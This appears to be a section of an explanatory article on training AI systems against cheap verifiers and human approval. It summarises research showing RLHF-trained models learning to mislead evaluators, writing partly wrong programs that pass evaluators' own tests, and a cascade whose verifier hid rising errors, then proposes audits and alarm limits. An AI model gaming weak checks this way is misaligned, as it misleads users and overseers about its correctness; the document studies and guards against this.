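| 0 | 700 | 100 | 86% |
| 1 | 850 | 125 | 85% |
| 2 | 925 | 156 | 83% |
| 3 | 963 | 195 | 80% |

After three rounds, the generator is more accurate, with 767 correct answers instead of 600. But an approved answer is less likely to be correct than before, and the number of wrong answers reaching users has nearly doubled. The system appears to improve quickly because the verifier's rejection rate has fallen from 30% to 4%.

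### Training on human approval

People can also act as the verifier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes the model's mistakes more convincing. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

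Human ratings are expensive, so the training used substitutes. The table shows how often evaluators approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a scorer trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, with a scorer trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
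| Programs, rewarded for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The programming experiment most closely resembles a selection-based system. Wen and colleagues chose the two easiest tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program. After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that passed all of the evaluators' own tests.

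Later work casts doubt on how typical these results are. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software cut the passages so short that, for about 87% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The scorer didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to write convincing answers but can hardly learn to give correct ones.

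Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and repeated the training with the general scorer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the faults restored, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the scorer's ratings rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, in which the software had also cut off roughly a third of the prompts.

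*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original study's team, who say that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the scorer to imitate people who have no time to read long sources. The original study is therefore reasonable evidence that training against a weak check can produce persuasive errors, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

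### A loop that hid its own errors

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied training in a *cascade*, where a cheap model answers every request, a verifier checks the answers, and a stronger model replaces those the verifier rejects. The replacements then become training examples for the cheap model. Unlike in the loop described above, approved outputs don't become training examples, but the cheap model still gets no corrections for mistakes that the verifier accepts.

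The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the cheap model and GPT-4o mini as the verifier, on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The verifier couldn't see the official answers, which the researchers used to measure the true error rate on 300 problems kept out of training.

| Measurement | Error rate of delivered answers |
|---|---|
| The verifier's estimate, with training | About 3% in every round |
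| Official answers, with training | Between 14% and 32% |
| Official answers, without training | About 13% |

Training made the cheap model worse, but the verifier's estimate did not reflect this. This was a single training run, so the exact figures could differ in another, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Training on every other source of corrections that Rajput and colleagues tried also made the small models worse.

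They also tested a better verifier, GPT-4.1, which accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers on difficult mathematics problems. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. The stronger model then had to answer nearly half of the problems, which removed much of the saving.

The rest of the paper is theory and simulation. Rajput and colleagues argue that even if training improved the cheap model, it would mostly remove errors that the verifier can detect. The error rate among delivered answers would therefore level off above zero, at or below the cheap model's initial error rate multiplied by f. In the example with 1,000 requests, this upper limit is 40% × 25%, or 10%. They never observed this leveling off in language models, because none of their training runs improved one.

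They did observe it in a simulation with a simple classifier and artificial data. The error rate among delivered answers fell from 33% to 25% when the classifier trained only on corrections, and to 30% when it also trained on its own approved answers. The verifier's estimate was about 5% in both cases. Training on approved answers therefore reduced the improvement but didn't make the system worse than it was at the start. The study didn't test whether precision would fall in a real system, as it does in the example above.

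### Regular audits and alarm limits

After any planned change, the developer should run the new version on a sample of current requests and audit its approved outputs before publishing a figure for it. If users need the new version before the audit is finished, the developer can label it as not yet audited.

Small regular audits can catch unannounced changes. For instance, users may start sending harder requests, or a supplier may update its model. Experts could grade 20 randomly chosen approved outputs each week and raise an alarm if six or more are wrong. Every five weeks, the developer could also combine the grades and raise an alarm if 20 or more of the 100 outputs are wrong.

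| True precision | Alarm from 20 outputs | Alarm from 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 20% | 54% |
| 70% | 58% | 99% |

The weekly check will probably catch a fall in precision to 70% within two weeks, but a fall to 80% could take months to notice without the combined check. If precision stays at 88%, the weekly check gives a false alarm about once every nine months. The developer should set the limits in advance, because it's easy to explain away six wrong outputs after seeing them.

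After an alarm, the developer should stop quoting the old figure and grade a new full-size sample. The system or its requests may have changed, but the original estimate may also have been too high, since an audit result of 88% is compatible with a true precision of 80%.

The acceptance rate, the average score and the number of attempts are easy to track every day. A sudden shift in any of them is a good reason to audit early. Steady values don't show that precision is unchanged, because all three measures depend on the verifier, as does the 3% estimate in the cascade.

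Regular audits detect errors but do little to remove them. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, checking a random 40% of items and training on the errors found there lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%. Combining four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14% but required four checks for every answer.
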